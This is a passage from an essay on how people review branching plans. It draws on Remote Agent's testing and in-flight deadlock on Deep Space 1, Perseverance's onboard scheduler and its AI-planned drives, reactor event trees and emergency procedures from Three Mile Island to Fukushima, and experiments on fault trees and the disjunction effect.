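The number of nodes has doubled and average branching has fallen from 3 to 1.83, so the number of edges, which is the product of the two, has risen from 9 to 11. The complexity score has improved only because each label is now a single condition. The labels can be short because the current node indicates which stage the rover has reached. "Collect" appears at several nodes, and each needs only the conditions for its own stage.

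To find such graphs, the program removes states the rover can never reach and merges neighbouring states into ranges such as "less than 57 seconds". It also tries splitting nodes in two, and keeps a split if it lowers the complexity score. The user can let the program give up a set fraction of the expected reward, for example by ignoring a few exceptions in an otherwise uniform range.

Even without that sacrifice, the graph can be less robust than the table. Suppose the rover slips from position 7 to position 6 while collecting data, which the model does not allow for. The table has an entry for position 6, so the rover would do whatever is best from there. Under the graph, it would check only the time and keep trying to collect data where there is none. The graph matches the policy's behaviour only if the model is right about which states are reachable.

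The measure is also a judgement about what makes plans hard to read. Horstmann and Zilberstein call complexity subjective, and they chose these three factors because their effect seemed obvious.

More recent work leaves the plan as it is and adds an explanation. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) uses language models to explain the routes that a planner produces for a lunar rover, so that people who don't know the planner can follow them. The planner uses maps of underground ice and probabilities for how fast the rover will travel. Such explanations may be easier to read than a graph, but they are separate from the plan, so a reviewer also has to check that the two agree. Horstmann and Zilberstein's graph avoids this problem because it is the plan the rover carries out.

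### Testing Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA gave control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 to Remote Agent, a program that made its own plans. Ground staff could give it goals such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine 90% of the time. Its planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, and its executive broke these down into commands. A third component diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. If a repair failed, the planner made a new plan. The staff therefore could not review every plan in advance, and had to establish that the program would make and carry out good ones.

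Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how the team tested it. The most realistic test equipment ran no faster than real time and was in heavy demand, so one such testbed allowed only ten tests in four weeks. The team ran most tests on faster, simpler simulators:

| Test platform | Top speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | 35 × real time | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
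| Babybed, a simple simulator | 7 × real time | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed, with a flight-type processor | Real time | 10 |
| Hotbench, with spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Real time | 2 |

Over two years, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner. Many of the planner's problems were found only in the last four months, after its formal tests had ended. In most of these cases, the planner ran out of time before finding a plan. The tests had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but it could take over an hour. One failure depended on a combination of three timings, while the automatic tests covered only combinations of two.

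By then it was too late to repeat the full set of tests, so the team concentrated on when the spacecraft might need a new plan. A fault could require replanning at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day mission. The team identified 25 moments when the form of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests revealed two more bugs. They also showed that the planner would fail if started at about 0.5% of the possible times, or 14 minutes in total, and the team prepared procedures for that case.

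This resembles the readable graph, in which one condition covers a range of times. The approach depends on the planner behaving similarly throughout each range, which the team inferred from its knowledge of the planner's model of the spacecraft.

Late in the project, fixing a bug was risky because any change required new tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to fly with a known bug and avoid the situations that would trigger it. As a last resort, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection could switch Remote Agent off.

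### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent's executive ran several concurrent tasks, which took turns on the processor. This creates another kind of branching, because the order of the tasks' steps can vary from run to run. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Testers have little control over this order, so they may run the same test many times without seeing the one order that causes a failure.

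A model checker can go through all the orders. In 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used one called SPIN on part of the executive, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They spent 12 person-weeks condensing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. SPIN then checked whether every task gives up its claims on the spacecraft's equipment before it ends, and whether a task stops if something it depends on breaks. Each version of the model took no more than 20 seconds to check.

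The analysis revealed five errors, four of which violated these conditions. One was in a task that watches for problems. The task checks whether anything new has happened and, if not, goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If the signal arrives after the check but before the task falls asleep, it is missed, and the task may never respond. Havelund and colleagues recommended making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

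Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. It handled a simulated camera fault by making a new plan, photographed asteroids and started the engine. At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team realised that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down on schedule. The spacecraft was healthy, but Remote Agent's executive had stopped working because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other, a situation called a deadlock.

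The cause was the same type of error that SPIN had found in 1997, but in a part of the program written after that analysis had ended. The plan had not caused the failure, and a reviewer could have approved every task in it without foreseeing that the program carrying it out would get stuck.

The error had not appeared in over 300 hours of system tests. McHale quotes team member Nicola Muscettola as saying that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. As with the reactors, a clean test record is weak evidence against rare failures. An error that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 runs, and that figure assumes that timing in flight resembles timing on the ground. Havelund and colleagues note that the order of steps is highly sensitive to differences in timing.

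Within days they tested whether their methods could have found the error beforehand. On a Friday afternoon, some of them began reading the code without knowing where the fault was, and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Colleagues modelled part of this code and had found the deadlock by Sunday morning, helped by the fact that several of them recognised the pattern from 1997. The model checker confirmed the suspicion only after people had narrowed the search.

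The Deep Space 1 team found the cause independently by Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction. Mission managers decided not to send it, because they worried more about an insufficiently tested change than about an unlikely repeat of the deadlock. On Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the faulty code still in place and completed its remaining objectives. This time a lost message left it with incorrect information about the engine's state, but the error was harmless.

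In their review, Bernard and colleagues concluded that their tests had concentrated on Remote Agent's knowledge of the spacecraft and should have covered its general-purpose reasoning programs more thoroughly. They recommended formally verifying these programs. Formal verification is expensive, but several missions can share the cost because the programs stay the same from one mission to the next.

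### Perseverance reschedules its own day

For more than two years after it landed in February 2021, the Perseverance rover still mainly followed a schedule of times that people had set in advance. On 5 October 2023, it began using an onboard planner. According to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026), the planner adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take. For example, if an activity ends early, the rover can start the next one sooner or sleep to save energy.

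Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, describe why the rover's planner is difficult to test. It reschedules between 5 and 55 times a Martian day, about 16 on average. Each time, the rest of the day can change, so the team could not test every course the day might take. The team tested individual abilities, such as managing energy and heating equipment before use, and supplemented these tests with plans the rover had already carried out. It dropped formal testing on random variations because it had data from about 500 Martian days of operations. Reich and Chien say that such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

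The design also makes the planner more predictable. The planner adds activities to the schedule one at a time and never moves an earlier one. This suits the rover's slow computer and prevents the endless searching that was a problem in Remote Agent's planner. Engineers showed that each part of the calculation must end. But the planner can miss a better schedule that requires moving an earlier activity. Engineers can later rerun the same code on Earth from the rover's recorded starting conditions to trace how it reached a decision.

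The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA, gave the planner more freedom in stages. At first, according to JPL, activities could take more or less time or shift in the schedule, but their order was fixed. Later, the planner could also reorder activities within limits and add optional ones. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%.

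### Drives planned by a generative model

The onboard planner schedules the rover's activities, but people normally choose its routes by studying images and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For two drives in December 2025, JPL had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, plan the routes instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says that the model used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulders and sand ripples, then laid out a path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

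Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how JPL engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through the simulation they use every day to predict the rover's positions and look for hazards. They checked more than 500,000 variables, a figure that measures the detail of the check, not the number of branches. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says how many variations of the drives, such as different amounts of wheel slip, the engineers simulated.

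The rover's drivers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In its example, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Photographs taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images, and the drivers divided the route more precisely there. Sand can be a serious hazard, and in 2009 it permanently trapped an earlier rover, Spirit. A simulation can allow for ripples only if its terrain data include them, so the drivers' extra information was an important part of the check.

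This plan was easier to review than most contingent plans because it was close to linear. The waypoints were fixed, so a reviewer could draw the whole route on a map. AutoNav, the rover's existing system for steering around obstacles between waypoints, made the decisions that depended on what the rover saw. The drives therefore tested whether people can check a route written by a generative model, but not whether they can check a branching policy.

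According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using the model this way will halve route-planning time. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that by 11 October 2026 the rover had driven more than 45 kilometres since landing. The two December drives make up about 1% of that distance. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, told JPL that generative AI and other tools could eventually help rovers handle drives of a kilometre or more. On drives that long, more of the route would lie beyond the rover's ground-level photographs, so the drivers would have less of the information that led them to change the route in December.

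## Reactor emergency procedures before and after Three Mile Island

A nuclear reactor can't just stop and wait when the instructions run out, as a Mars rover usually can. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% as much as before, and that heat has to be removed. Operators therefore need plans written in advance. In 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had such plans but misjudged which kind of accident they were facing. The industry then rewrote its procedures so that operators can make the most urgent choices without knowing what has gone wrong.

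### Thirty-two ways a pipe break can go

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to work out the branches of a reactor accident and their probabilities. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen to lead it, and he proposed calculating the probabilities of many chains of component failures and adding them up.

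The study listed accidents with event trees, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) explains. An event tree starts from one fault and follows what can happen next, depending on which safety systems work. (A fault tree goes the other way, from a failure back to its possible causes, and the study used fault trees to estimate how often each system would fail.) Suppose a pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water breaks. Five things then have to happen:

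1. The control rods stop the chain reaction.
2. Emergency cooling keeps the core, which holds the fuel, from overheating.
3. Sprays or filters remove radioactive material from the air in the containment building around the reactor.
4. Another system removes heat from that building, so that steam pressure does not burst it.
5. The building itself stays sealed.

Each of the five either works or fails, so the tree has 2^5 = 32 paths. All five work on the first path, where the consequences are small, and all five fail on the last.

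Many such paths make no physical sense. To show how to remove them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a slightly different tree. It leaves out the control rods and splits emergency cooling into injection, which refills the reactor soon after the break, and recirculation, which cools it from then on. This gives 32 paths again. But if injection fails, the core melts, recirculation no longer matters and the building is sure to fail. If heat removal fails, the building and recirculation eventually fail too. Only 12 paths are left:

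| What works and what fails | Still open | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, heat removal and recirculation work | Air cleaning, containment | 4 |
| Injection and heat removal work, recirculation fails | Air cleaning | 2 |
| Injection works, heat removal fails | Air cleaning | 2 |
| Injection fails | Air cleaning, heat removal | 4 |

The analysts then added a thirteenth path, for a loss of electric power, because every system except the building itself needs electricity. If four systems each fail once in 100 demands, independently of one another, all four fail together once in 100 million demands. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 demands, all four fail together at least that often.

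A reviewer can read 13 paths in a few minutes, but must also check the physics behind every path that the analysts removed. Real trees are larger because several systems may perform one function, and because the size and location of the break matter. Considering every combination would have meant hundreds or thousands of cases, so the analysts kept those they thought could add significantly to the risk.

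### Whether anyone can show that the list is complete

In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the method but criticised how the study had applied it. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. Lewis said on the television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

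The group accepted that a reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths and that no event tree can cover them all in a mathematical sense. Some conditions do not fit the format, such as a valve that leaks instead of being open or shut, or a fire, which can be of any size. Analysts can hope to show that the missing paths add little to the risk, and the group called an omission significant if adding it would at least double the total.

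Analysts can estimate how much risk they leave out by discarding paths they have thought of, because they can add up rough probabilities for those paths. The study's team had done this and found the sum small. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt the result, though they had not checked it independently. Analysts cannot add up probabilities for paths nobody has thought of, so the evidence about those was indirect. Since the study appeared, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the risk. Several hundred reactor-years had also passed without a core melt or a clear warning of an unlisted accident, except possibly a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama.

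Some members concluded from this that unlisted accidents could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could show, for such a complex system, that the combined probability of known and unknown accidents was well below the limit set by experience. Kaplan and Garrick's formula supports his caution. After 300 years of reactor operation without a core melt, a rate of one per 1,000 years still keeps 74% of its credibility. In experiments, people who looked at a fault tree with missing branches also underestimated how much was missing.

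The study had found that small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error contributed a good deal to the risk, but the group also complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The group's report is dated September 1978, less than seven months before the accident at Three Mile Island, which combined all three factors.

### What the operators saw

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), reconstructed the accident almost minute by minute. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. That water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core. All this was normal. Five seconds later the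 relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

A light on the control panel went out when the electric power that had opened the valve went off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

The operators judged the amount of water in the reactor by the level in the pressurizer, a tank in which steam above the water keeps the whole cooling system under pressure. That level was already rising when, two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, and the level rose further. The operators had been trained not to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because its pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick switched one off and cut the other to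 less than 100 gallons a minute.

The reactor was in fact running short of water. Within five and a half minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that the water began to boil. Steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose as the core lost its cooling. The operators responded by draining more water. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity.

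| Observation | What the operators made of it | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Valve light off | The valve had closed | The power that opened it was off |
| High level in the pressurizer | Too much water | Water displaced by steam |
| Hot pipe below the valve | Heat left over from its brief opening | Steam still escaping |
| Water on the containment floor | Source unknown | Water from the open valve |
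| More neutrons than normal | Nothing in particular | Steam in the core |

The circumstances help explain several of these mistakes. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. One written procedure gave a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, but a slight leak had kept the pipe near that temperature for some time, so the operators were used to ignoring it. The pipe reached 285°F during the accident. Eight minutes into the accident, the operators also discovered that two closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators. The President's Commission found that this had no significant effect on the outcome, but it further distracted the operators.

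Like the agent in the Wumpus puzzle, the operators discarded the states that did not fit what they observed. Because the light and the level were misleading, they ruled out the true state within minutes. The updating rule has no step for restoring a discarded state, so they found another explanation for each later observation or left it unexplained.

### Procedures that start with a diagnosis

The plant's procedures were event-based: each dealt with one kind of accident, such as a loss of cooling water. Operators had to identify the accident before its instructions could help them. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, noted in a separate statement that nothing in the procedures led step by step from the control room readings to the underlying problem, although operators were supposed to follow written procedures closely. The full commission found the relevant procedures so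 confusing that a reader could take them to support what the operators did.

In an earlier accident at another plant, operators had also turned off the emergency cooling by mistake. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor systems for both plants, urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none.

Safety analysis had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which develop so fast that only automatic equipment can respond. The President's Commission points out that smaller faults develop slowly and depend more on what people do. The Reactor Safety Study gave small leaks and human error more weight, but its event trees still followed equipment rather than decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that the term "event tree" replaced "decision tree" because largely automatic safety systems leave few decisions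 to make. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the study's estimates might be too pessimistic, and that a major reason was that it gave no credit for human adaptability. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps worked, but an operator turned them down. An event tree that shows only whether injection works or fails can hide the difference between pumps that fail and pumps that someone turns down.

### Watching functions instead of naming accidents

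The accident would have remained minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. Even without knowing about the valve, they could have done this if they'd had the rule they needed, one that tied the pumps' use to the condition of the core.

Symptom-based procedures are built on such rules. In the version for reactors designed by the American company Westinghouse, operators watch six critical safety functions, listed here in order of priority:

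1. Subcriticality: the chain reaction stays shut down.
2. Core cooling: water carries enough heat away from the fuel.
3. Heat sink: the steam generators can take up that heat.
4. Integrity: the reactor vessel is not cooling so quickly under pressure that it might crack.
5. Containment: the building remains sealed and its pressure under control.
6. Inventory: the cooling system holds the right amount of water.

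The pressurizer level, which had dominated the operators' thinking at Three Mile Island, belongs to the last of these.

Each function has a status tree, a short series of yes/no questions about instrument readings that leads to a colour. Green means the function is in order, and yellow means something is off normal but the crew may decide when to deal with it. Orange calls for prompt action and red for immediate action. If any function is red, the crew leaves whatever procedure it is using and starts the one for restoring that function. If several are red, the crew starts with the one highest on the list. If none is red, the same rule applies to orange.

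Six functions with four colours each could give 4^6 = 4,096 combinations, too many to write separate instructions for. But the priority rule leaves at most 13 different responses across all of them: one for each function in red, one for each in orange, and continuing the current procedure. The restoration procedures also branch, but a reviewer can check them one at a time.

Plants still use event-based instructions. After any emergency shutdown, the crew starts with the same general procedure. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, operators first verify that the automatic systems have acted and then diagnose the situation using a predefined logic. If they identify a broken pipe, for example, they follow a procedure for broken pipes, which usually gives a smoother recovery than general instructions could. Meanwhile, someone keeps checking the status trees. If the diagnosis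 is wrong and a function begins to fail, its colour on the tree should change regardless of what the crew believes.

### One status tree, step by step

The tree for core cooling relies mainly on thermometers just above the fuel. When the main cooling pumps are off, it runs as follows:

1. Is the water leaving the core below 1,200°F (about 650°C)? If not, the result is red.
2. Is it safely below its boiling point at the current pressure? If so, the result is green.
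3. Is it below 700°F (about 370°C)?
4. Is the water level in the reactor vessel above a set minimum?

The result is yellow if the answers to the last two questions are both yes, orange if one is no, and red if both are no. If a main pump is running, the tree skips the third question and uses a different water-level reading, and the result is yellow or orange.

In the accident, the core would have failed the second test after five and a half minutes, when the water reached its boiling point. The crew could not have answered every question, because the reactor had no gauge for the water level in the vessel, an instrument that American regulators later required. But temperature and pressure were enough to show that core cooling was no longer green, and under the restoration procedure, the crew would have had to make sure that emergency water was flowing. As the core dried out and its temperature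 rose, the result would have moved towards red.

A stuck valve, a broken pipe and a cause that nobody has listed can all lead to the same answers in a status tree, and using the tree doesn't require knowing which one occurred. Every possible set of readings leads to some colour, so no accident falls outside the tree. As with the 32-row table in the introductory section, how well the status trees work depends on which facts they test.

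Engineers chose the six functions because they protect the metal tubes around the fuel, the closed cooling system and the containment building. Radioactive material can reach the public in large amounts only by getting past all three of these barriers. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether there are other ways to break a barrier, which is a smaller question than whether there are other ways for an accident to begin.

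However, one response has to suit every cause that produces the same readings. Falling pressure can mean a broken pipe, a broken steam line or a leaking tube in a steam generator. If a tube is leaking, the crew also has to isolate that generator to keep radioactive water from escaping. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines. Volume I* finds that the new approach could in theory produce effective guidelines, but that different accidents with similar symptoms might lead to an unclear diagnosis and a poor response.

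Its remedy is a new use for event trees. For each serious accident with several failures, analysts write down what the operators must do at each stage and what symptoms they would see, then check whether the guidelines lead operators to the right action. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency-procedure guidelines. Volume II* applied this method to the Westinghouse guidelines, using trees for Zion 1, a reactor in Illinois, before the instructions for restoring functions were complete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise expects a plant's emergency guidelines to be based on an analysis of accidents specific to its design. The list of accidents, once part of the procedures, is thus now part of how they are tested. The procedures still give operators a response to an accident missing from the list, but nobody has tested that response against that accident.

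The trees also depend on accurate instrument readings. Operators originally worked through the trees on paper, and Westinghouse later designed a computer display to replace the paper version. A computer can check six trees much faster than a person can, but both can get a wrong result from a faulty sensor.

### Fukushima: no readings and no power

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The three reactors in operation shut down and diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the generators those reactors relied on. At Units 1 and 2 it also disabled the battery supply, and most of the control-room instruments stopped working. Unit 3 kept some battery power for more than a day, but the cores of all three reactors melted.

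The reactors were of a different type from those at Three Mile Island and had their own symptom-based procedures, but these also started from instrument readings. Workers took batteries from cars to power a few instruments again. That evening, the restored gauge at Unit 1 showed water above the top of the fuel, but later analyses concluded that the fuel was already uncovered. The gauge compares the water in the reactor with a reference column of water, and it probably gave this falsely reassuring reading because heat had boiled part of that column away.

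Staff were also unsure for hours whether a backup cooling system at Unit 1 was working. It needed no pump, but the loss of power had caused some of its valves to close. At the other reactors, staff knew the cores needed water but had little means of supplying it. Fire engines could pump water in only after staff had lowered the pressure in the reactor, and the valves that released the pressure needed electricity to open.

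The claim that such procedures work whatever the cause therefore holds only if the cause leaves operators with trustworthy readings and at least one working way to restore each function. The thirteenth path in the 1975 event tree had already shown how a loss of power disables several safety systems at once. At Fukushima, the flood also left operators without the means to find out what had failed.

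Severe-accident guidelines cover the period after the core has begun to melt or can no longer be saved. American plants introduced them voluntarily in the 1990s, and the industry revised them after Fukushima. Their first aim is to keep the containment building intact and limit the release of radioactive material. They leave more to judgement than emergency procedures do, because many of the actions can also do harm. For example, water cools damaged fuel, but it can also react with the hot metal around the fuel to produce explosive hydrogen. Releasing gas from the building may keep it from bursting, but also lets some radioactive material out. A team of engineers outside the control room weighs such choices. In 2015 the NRC decided not to make these guidelines compulsory.

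A 2012 order requires American plants to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment, stored so that a flood or earthquake is unlikely to destroy it. Crews first use the installed equipment, then connect the portable equipment, and later receive more from two national depots. They also have instructions for reading important sensors with hand-held meters if the control room loses power.

An inspector can check much of this without predicting what will go wrong. Suppose a plant's batteries last eight hours and a crew needs five to connect a portable generator. The plan has three hours to spare, whether a flood, a storm or a grid fault cut the power. The inspector can time the crew, but still has to consider what the same event might do to the road, the storage building or the crew, and may again miss a case.

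### How crews perform with the new procedures

Major accidents are too rare to show how well people use these procedures, so most of the evidence comes from simulators. According to Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance*, procedures must be symptom-based, yet also deal with several events and failures at once.

In trials at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway in the 2000s, 14 crews of licensed operators faced a leaking steam-generator tube. In the simpler version, all but one crew identified and isolated the damaged generator within the 20 minutes allowed. In the harder version, a steam line broke first, and the radiation alarms that normally indicate a leaking tube did not go off. Half the crews missed the 25-minute limit. Without those alarms, the procedures did not lead them directly to the right branch, so they had to work out from other readings that a tube was leaking.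 The delays did not mean that the core was in danger, but they show that a crew's response can still depend heavily on diagnosis when familiar symptoms are missing.

Seven of the crews also faced a relief valve that kept leaking while its indicator showed it closed. None of them shut the backup valve within five minutes. Five minutes is a short time to notice a partial leak, but these crews had better procedures and training than the 1979 operators, and the indicator still misled all seven, much as the light had at Three Mile Island.

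## Experiments on how people reason about branches

A reviewer usually checks a plan before anything has happened, whereas the crews in the Halden trials had to work out which branch of their procedure they were on during the accident. The reviewer has to notice missing branches and think through the ones that are there. Psychologists and economists have tested people on both tasks, mostly with small problems about cars, coin tosses and auctions.

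### Missing branches in a fault tree

In *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked them to estimate how many out of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Most branches listed more specific faults.

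Other groups saw a tree with three of the branches removed. Someone who noticed the gap would have moved the missing cases to "all other problems". Students moved only a small part of them:

| Branches removed | "All other problems" should have been | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8 |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1 | 22.7 |

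The correct figures come from the group that saw the full tree, which assigned a total of 39 cases to the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Students who saw a tree without those branches assigned only 6.2 more cases to "all other problems", about a sixth of the missing 39, and spread the rest over the branches they could still see.

Experienced mechanics did better, but they still raised their estimate for "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

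Fischhoff and colleagues explained the result by availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, since a fault left off the tree comes to mind less easily. Hirt and Castellan (1988) tested a rival explanation, that people redefine the remaining categories, and Russo and Kolzow (1994) took it up again. Someone who finds no ignition branch may count an ignition fault under the battery, since both are electrical. That person remembers the fault but gives estimates that look like those of someone who forgot it. People may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, which is often sensible.

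Which explanation is right makes little difference for a plan. If the plan has no branch for a faulty ignition and the reviewer counts that fault under "battery", a driver who follows the plan will still charge the battery. The reviewer will also think the plan more complete than it is. Kaplan and Garrick's proposal to add an "other" scenario therefore depends on estimating its probability from records, because people who estimate it by looking at the list are likely to put it too low.

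Whoever draws the tree can also influence the estimates without leaving anything out. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more weight when the tree split it into two, but that adding detail to the branches had little effect.

### The same choice after either outcome

Missing branches are hard to notice because the plan doesn't mention them. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky argue that people also neglect branches they know about. Their experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. When players knew their opponent had competed, 3% cooperated. When they knew their opponent had cooperated, 16% did. When they didn't know, 37% cooperated, although competing paid better in either case.

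Many of these players violated the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage stated in 1954. If someone prefers one option when they know that an event has happened, and also when they know that it hasn't, they should prefer that option when they don't know. The principle gives a simple way to check a plan. If the same action is right on both branches, the plan doesn't need to branch there.

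Tversky and Shafir named the violation the "disjunction effect" in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). In one problem, students imagined they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told they had passed, 54% chose to buy it, as did 57% of those told they had failed. Of those who would not learn the result for two days, only 32% chose to buy it, and 61% chose to pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew.

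Another problem used a coin toss that paid $200 on heads and cost $100 on tails. Participants imagined that they had played once and decided whether to play again. 
The share who accepted was 69% after a win, 59% after a loss, and only 36% when they did not know the result. The same 98 people answered all three versions, with at least a week between them.

Tversky and Shafir suggest that people want a reason for what they do. A winner can afford to risk some of the money, and a loser wants to win it back. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason, and is reluctant to think through both outcomes, so may not notice that they lead to the same choice. People obeyed the principle once the researchers made them aware of what they would choose after each outcome, which supports this explanation.

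### Replications of the disjunction effect

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the coin-toss result. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020) report in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* that Kühberger, Komunska and Perner found no significant effect in 2001 with the original stakes, smaller stakes or real money. In *Replication*, Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated both problems with 890 people online and reproduced the holiday result, with a slightly larger effect than the original, but not the coin-toss result.

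The group percentages are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) give an example in which half the people would play again if they knew they had won but not if they knew they had lost, and the other half would do the reverse. Then 50% would play in each case, and possibly nobody would play without knowing the result. This doesn't violate the sure-thing principle, because no one wanted to play in both cases.

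They derive the condition that group percentages must meet if everyone obeys the principle. Let *w*, *l* and *u* be the shares who would play after a win, after a loss and without knowing. At most (1 − *w*) + (1 − *l*) of the people refuse in at least one of the known cases, so at least *w* + *l* − 1 accept in both, and they must also accept without knowing. The same reasoning about refusals gives an upper limit:

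*w* + *l* − 1 ≤ *u* ≤ *w* + *l*

When Tversky and Shafir gave each version of the coin toss to a different group, the shares were 69%, 57% and 38%. The lower limit is 69% + 57% − 100% = 26%, which is below 38%, so the data are compatible with everyone obeying the principle. The holiday problem has the same weakness, since its lower limit is 11%, well below the 32% who bought. Also, a student who wanted the holiday only if they passed had a good reason to wait.

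Stronger evidence comes from asking the same people all three questions. Of Tversky and Shafir's 98 participants, 40 accepted after a win and also after a loss, and 26 of these 40 refused when they did not know the result. The answer patterns that Broekaert and colleagues collected from later experiments, including one by Lambdin and Burdsal in 2007, give much lower rates of refusal:

| Experiment | Participants | Accepted after either outcome | Of these, refused without knowing |
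|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 40 | 65% |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 35 | 13 | 23% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 21 | 43% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, mixed order | 94 | 27 | 19% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 184 | 18% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 415 | 161 | 17% |

Some refusals are probably due to chance. Broekaert and colleagues point out that a person who is close to undecided may answer the same question differently on different occasions. If people accept this bet seven times in ten, whatever they know, then 30% of those who have accepted twice will refuse the third time. Refusal rates of 17% to 23% are therefore no evidence of bad reasoning, though the original 65% is hard to explain this way.

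Broekaert and colleagues found that the order of the questions mattered for more cautious participants. Those who first answered the questions with known results were less willing to play when the result was unknown, while those who started with the unknown results were more willing. The bolder participants, who had accepted every bet offered to them, showed neither effect.

The disjunction effect is therefore too unreliable to show that people in general can't combine two branches that lead to the same choice. Economists have since found firmer evidence using problems with a correct answer, where a preference for waiting or for risk can explain fewer of the mistakes.

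### Too many cases or too much uncertainty

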